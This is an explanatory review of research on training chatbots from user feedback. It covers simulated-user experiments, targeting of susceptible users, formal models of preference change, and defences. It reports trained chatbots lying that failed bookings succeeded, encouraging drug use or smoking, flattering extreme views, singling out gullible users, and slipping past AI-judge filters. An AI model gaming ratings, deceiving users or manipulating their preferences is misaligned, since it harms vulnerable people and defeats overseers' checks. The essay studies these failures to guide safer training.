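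In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use "feedback gaming" to mean exploiting flaws in how people rate answers. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changed preferences, though they acknowledge that some cases fit both. The difference matters because better information can correct a misled judgement, but it can't show whether a developer should serve a person's old preferences or new ones.

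### Training on users who can be misled

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or violence | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Say the booking worked, ignore the error, or talk the user out of the trip |
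| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A user asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot held 160 conversations of one or two exchanges with another model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO. They then began the next round with the updated chatbot, which made this a small closed feedback loop with simulated users.

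The original chatbot behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour also spread between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on action advice consistently lied about failed bookings.

#### Targeting a small minority

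Every simulated user in these experiments rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy talk because many people would be grateful to a chatbot that talked them out of a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot saw notes about each user, and the notes on susceptible users suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

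The chatbot still learned to target susceptible users after the researchers removed the word "gullible" from the notes. In further tests, half the users were susceptible, and the researchers varied the clues that distinguished them. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red. When both groups began with identical messages, the chatbot could identify susceptible users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

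Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. The chatbot's own explanations were also an unreliable check. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good.

#### Safety training and filters

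Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix publicly available safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on therapy talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The other was to have an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge still missed much of this behaviour, even though it could see the error that the user couldn't and its instructions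 listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

The filters failed in therapy talk and political questions because the judge caught most of the obvious cases but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. They failed in booking assistance and action advice because the harmful conversations were subtle enough to pass. This fits the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that training a model to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

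#### Larger models and a different training method

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were susceptible. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues had used KTO and picked out the best-rated conversations from 160 different prompts, so a single unusual harmful reply could enter the training data. GRPO mainly reinforces answers that the model already gives fairly often.

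Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They exploited these users more in the other two settings, action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models seem to respond better to clear signs that they should be careful, but they are also better at detecting a tone that invites agreement.

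Safety training explained the protection in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. But a model's behaviour before feedback training poorly predicted its behaviour afterwards. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models all initially treated the two groups the same, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than the smaller models in its family. A developer therefore can't establish that a feedback loop is safe just by testing the model beforehand.

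#### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

No real person took part in either study, and the simulated users rewarded harmful replies partly because of how the researchers had prompted them. Some details were also artificial. The booking tool always failed. In the action-advice scenario, simulated users who followed the harmful advice had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly.

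Williams and colleagues reply that their simulation needs to be realistic for only a few people, because a model can learn in training to single out even a small minority. They say real users might reward bad answers because users like agreement, judge too soon, and can't see everything a chatbot does. They also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training made wrong answers more convincing to real evaluators.

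The point about minorities is a good reply to the claim that this could never happen, but it doesn't show how often it would. Real users rate few conversations, so the developer might receive very little feedback from a susceptible 2%. Simulated users also tend to be more flattering and generous than people, as PRISM-X and the customer-service experiments found, which could exaggerate the effect. The evidence from Wen and colleagues is weaker than it looked in 2024, because later work found serious faults in their training setup. The best evidence that real ratings can push models in the same direction comes from the GPT-4o update and the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, both outside these experiments.

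### When the model cannot tell users apart

A chatbot can target susceptible users only if it can recognise them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it mostly can't. The researchers used RLVER, a published method for training empathetic chatbots that uses a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In RLVER's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with this share set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%.

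The test used 1,000 real posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers judged half the posters to be at fault. An AI judge recorded whether the chatbot told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

The original model cleared 34% of the posters who were at fault, and training without validation-seeking users left that rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised the rate by 3 to 4 points. Asking the chatbot to say directly if they were in the wrong gave posters almost no protection. Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seeking users, the rate rose by 11 points for posters who asked and by 13 points for those who didn't.

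The chatbot had become more likely to clear everyone, though it was no worse at recognising who was at fault. According to the trend that Zhang and colleagues fitted, training with 50% validation-seekers raises the rate at which the chatbot clears posters from 34% to about 50% for those at fault, and from 61% to about 79% for the others. The gap between the two groups barely changes, so an evaluation that measured only the gap would not detect the problem.

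Using an AI judge as the reward reduced the problem but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reaction with a rating from a model that read the conversation without knowing the user's private goal. For posters at fault who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% validation-seekers and with none fell from 17 points to 13. The judge probably picked up users' preferences from their reactions, which it could still see in the conversation.

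When the chatbot was given each user's goal during training, it did target people, as Williams and colleagues had found. It told at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and was stricter with the others than the original model. Williams and colleagues' chatbot also targeted users based on an arbitrary clue, their favourite colour, but a meaningless tag did not produce targeting in the one run where Zhang and colleagues tried it. That run also developed differently in other ways, so it is only weak evidence against targeting based on arbitrary clues.

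A chatbot that can recognise the users who want validation can earn more reward by validating them, even if they are rare. Suppose validation earns 1 extra point of reward from a user who wants it and loses half a point with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, validating everybody increases total reward only when more than a third of them want it. Now suppose 2% want it, and 90% of these users and 1% of the others have a pleading tone. Among 10,000 users, 180 who want validation and 98 who don't will have this tone. Validating all 278 gains 180 points and loses 49, for a net gain of 131.

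The actual change was more gradual than in this calculation, and it began well below a third. One likely reason is that the chatbot rarely challenged users during training, so those who would have valued a challenge had few chances to reward one.

Hiding information about users therefore doesn't solve the problem. It can prevent a chatbot from singling out vulnerable people, but the chatbot may then treat everyone more like them. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy missed this change too. Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users, with one main model, but they tested it on real conflicts. They could compare six released empathetic chatbots with their original models, and five were more likely than the originals to clear posters of blame when the posters were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those chatbots differed from the originals in several ways, so the mix of users may not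 be the cause.

### When the AI changes what people want

Giving raters better information would fix the problem if the AI had only misled them, but not if it had changed their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that gets approval by shaping what they want.

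Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function. In their model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step the AI takes an action a in a situation s. The action affects both what happens next and the person's next state of mind, with probability

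P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

and a person in state of mind θ values the step at

R_θ(s, a, next s)

The same event can therefore have different values for the same person at different times, and the model doesn't say which value should count.

Here is an example with two steps. The AI can leave a person's preferences alone or spend the first step changing them.

| The AI's choice | Value of step 1 | Value of step 2 by the old preferences | Value of step 2 by the new preferences |
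|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 5 | 5 | The person never acquires them |
| Change them | 0 | −5 | 12 |

Leaving the preferences alone is worth 10. Changing them is worth 12 if the new preferences count in the second step, and −5 if the old ones do. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a developer might use:

| Which preferences count | Would the AI change them? |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | Yes, 12 against 10 |
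| Those the person ends up with | Yes, 12 against 10, if the new preferences also value step 1 at 0 |
| Those the person starts with | No, −5 against 10 |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | No, if they would have stayed the same |
| Those the person has at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No, the rule forbids it |
| Those the person has now, and only the next step matters | No, 0 against 5 |
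| One set that the developer considers correct | It depends on the set |
| All of them, and each must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | No, the old preferences object |

#### Education, addiction and persuasion

The numbers in the table, which may seem to favour the standards that leave people alone, could also describe education. A teenager might prefer playing games to learning mathematics, find a tutor boring at first, and later love the subject. Her evenings of study are worth 12 by her new preferences but are a waste by her old ones. Most people would want the tutor to go ahead. A standard that uses only her original preferences would prevent this, as would one that requires the tutoring to be worthwhile by both her old and new preferences.

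The numbers could also describe addiction. Suppose a betting app gives a man a dull first evening and then gets him hooked, so that he values every later evening of gambling at 12. We would approve of the app if we counted his preferences at each step, or those he ends up with. His preferences after longer experience might count against it, since many people come to regret their addictions. But some people never do, and the app would still look successful for them because they remain satisfied.

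Suppose a chatbot persuades a voter to care about a cause, either by giving accurate evidence or by inventing a scandal. Both methods could lead the voter from the same old preferences to the same new ones, so numbers based on those preferences could also be the same, even though the preferences changed for different reasons.

The numbers are identical for the tutor and the betting app, so no rule that uses only these numbers can accept the tutor and reject the app. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. To distinguish the two cases, a rule needs other information, such as whether the person asked for the influence, understood it and could stop it.

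Prior consent is plausibly part of the answer. Someone who enrols in a course wants to change, while the gambler never asked to become addicted. But consent isn't sufficient. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that served only the preferences he began with would encourage him to become a poet, and would keep him writing even after he came to hate it.

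New labels don't necessarily correct such changes. Once a person has adopted new preferences, their ratings will favour an AI that maintains them, so further training can preserve the change. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF for chatbots to the standard that counts a person's final preferences, since raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. The comparison simplifies somewhat, and their examples are deliberately small. They also assume that the developer knows everyone's preferences and how they change. This makes the result more worrying, because even with that knowledge the developer would still have to decide which influence is acceptable.

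### Training on data that the model has changed

Chatbots are one case of a more general problem. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable.

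A model can seem to improve without anyone liking it more if it drives dissatisfied users away. Suppose that 500 users approve of a chatbot's answers 90% of the time and another 500 approve 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. If half of the less satisfied group leave, average approval rises to about 77%.

Such shifts can be good, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But a system might also benefit from a harmful shift that its developer didn't intend. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the training method prevents the system from learning to act on it, and "revealed" if it doesn't. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click may never learn that changing its readers would bring more clicks later.

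*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

One of their examples translates into ratings like this. A model predicts what share of users will approve of encouraging answers, and the product gives such answers more often when the prediction is higher. Users get used to what they see, so actual approval is

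70% + 0.2 × (predicted approval − 50%)

If the model starts by predicting 70% approval, actual approval is 74%. After retraining on that result, it predicts 74%, and approval rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, both numbers settle at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. But stability only shows that the predictions match the behaviour they helped to create, not that users are better off at 75% than at 70%. The stable model also isn't the most accurate one. The model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83% and produces approval of about 77%. It overestimates approval, but its error is still smaller because it pushes users towards a more uniform taste, which is easier to predict.

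Retraining converges here because the model's influence on its raters is weak. If each extra point of predicted approval added more than a point of actual approval, the prediction would keep rising with each retraining until it reached a limit. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be no single stable model when influence is strong.

### How well the defences work

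#### Training on single conversations

A developer can reward each conversation separately, so that the model gains nothing during training from changing a user's later preferences. In the two-step example, an AI that considers only the first step leaves the person alone, because that earns a reward of 5 and changing their preferences earns 0. Over ten steps, changing their preferences would earn 108, judged by the preferences held at each step, while leaving them alone would earn 50. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in models with two possible sets of preferences, a sufficiently long horizon makes the change worthwhile if the new preferences give a higher average reward in the long run.

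But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that raises reward immediately. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate users from conversations of one or two exchanges. Short horizons can even make things worse. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, and a recommender trained only on immediate engagement isn't penalized for the lost trust.

Selection between models can also bring the long-term incentive back. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which an agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained one extra point in the next round. They rewarded each agent only for the current round, so it should have learned not to cooperate, and with ordinary training the agents almost never cooperated. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These agents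 often learned to cooperate, because those that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when the researchers compared them.

A company selects in a similar way if it trains a chatbot on single conversations but keeps whichever version people use most over several weeks. Krueger and colleagues tried moving agents between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. For a chatbot, this method would mean testing each version on users influenced by a different version.

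#### Penalties for moving too far

There is some theoretical support for stabilising a closed loop with a penalty of the same general kind as the KL penalty. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a model whose target has two parts: a stable signal, such as the real quality of a video, and the influence of the model's own last prediction. With a penalty on large predictions, each retraining gives

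next score = (signal + influence × current score) / (1 + penalty)

With a signal of 1, an influence of 2 and no penalty, the scores grow without limit (0, 1, 3, 7 and so on). With a penalty of 2, they settle at 1. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes retraining converge even if the influence is much stronger than the signal. If the influence is the same for every item, the final scores are proportional to the signal, so they rank items correctly.

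That condition is unlikely to hold for chatbots, because some answers influence people much more than others. Suppose that honest criticism has a signal of 1 and no influence on people's later ratings, while flattery has a signal of 0.5 and an influence of 2. Hardt's formula for this case is signal / (1 + penalty − influence), so with a penalty of 2, criticism ends with a score of 0.33 and flattery with 0.5. The penalty stabilises the loop but still leaves flattery, the worse answer, with the higher score. A KL penalty also differs from Hardt's because it pulls a policy towards its starting model rather than a score towards zero. If the developer resets the starting model at every release, the small changes that the penalty permits can add up to a large one.

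Zhang and colleagues' results show the same weakness in practice. They trained with a KL penalty, which limits how much a model changes but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Among models that had moved equally far from the original, those trained with more validation-seekers still cleared more people who were at fault.

#### Monitoring with feedback instead of training on it

A developer can collect users' ratings but keep them out of the reward. Training then doesn't target the ratings directly, so a drop in thumbs-up ratings after an update can be evidence of a problem. Complaints can also lead an investigator to a fault. Once the developer has checked that the complaint is justified, they fix the fault with a new rule or test. This is slower than training on the ratings directly, but a person reviews the feedback before an influenced rating can affect the next version of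 the model.

The separation between user ratings and training weakens if the developer keeps releasing whichever version gets the best ratings, because this selection is also a form of training. It shapes the model less than using ratings as a reward does, but its effect builds up over many releases. Average ratings also barely reflect the experience of a vulnerable 2% of users, and developers can't use satisfaction ratings to detect harm from responses that users like.

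Monitoring should therefore include direct measurements of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Both measurements matter, because good arguments can also change beliefs and a manipulative tactic may fail. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that anyone monitoring for manipulation must define it and have access to the model's outputs.

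A developer could test whether a chatbot is changing what its users want by keeping a random group of them on an older version and comparing their preferences with other users' months later. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI. The older version is an imperfect baseline because it influences people too.

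#### Delayed and reflective ratings

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress towards goals. The researchers acknowledge that such feedback is sparse and noisy. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections.

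Delaying the rating helps when people have been misled and eventually learn the truth. It can make the problem worse when the model changes people's preferences, because the influence has time to take effect. In the two-step example, somebody who asked for a rating only at the end would get a rating of 12 for the change.

A better method is to record what people want at the beginning and count an answer as a success only if it serves those wishes and people are also satisfied with it later. A student who signed up to learn mathematics and is later glad of it would count as a success. The gambler would not, because the result wasn't what they wanted at the beginning, and neither would the poet, who ended up unhappy. This method is cautious because it would reject a change that someone never asked for but would have been grateful for. It also still depends on people knowing when a chatbot has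 misled them.

### When closing the loop is reasonable

None of these defences is sufficient alone, but the risk varies a great deal between products. Training on users' feedback is reasonable if most of the following conditions hold, and the last is necessary in every case:

- Users soon find out whether an answer worked, without relying on the model's own account of it.
- The answers are unlikely to change what users count as a good result.
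- The developer checks separately how the model treats people who are easily influenced or who want validation, including when they ask for honesty.
- A bad update does little harm before somebody notices it, and users can recover from that harm.
- The developer keeps some evidence out of both training and the choice between versions, and withdraws an update if that evidence gets worse.

Code completion usually meets these conditions. A program runs or fails regardless of what the model claims about it, and a few weeks of suggestions probably won't change what a programmer wants the program to do. Reviews of business plans are a harder case. The café owner's rating on the day of the review isn't safe to train on, but a later report that the bank accepted or rejected the plan might be, if enough owners send one.

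Emotional support fails most of the conditions. People often can't check the advice, the conversation may change what they want, and validation may do the most harm to those who most want it. A developer can still read users' complaints, follow up with volunteers and test new versions for excessive agreement, but should not use users' immediate ratings as a reward.
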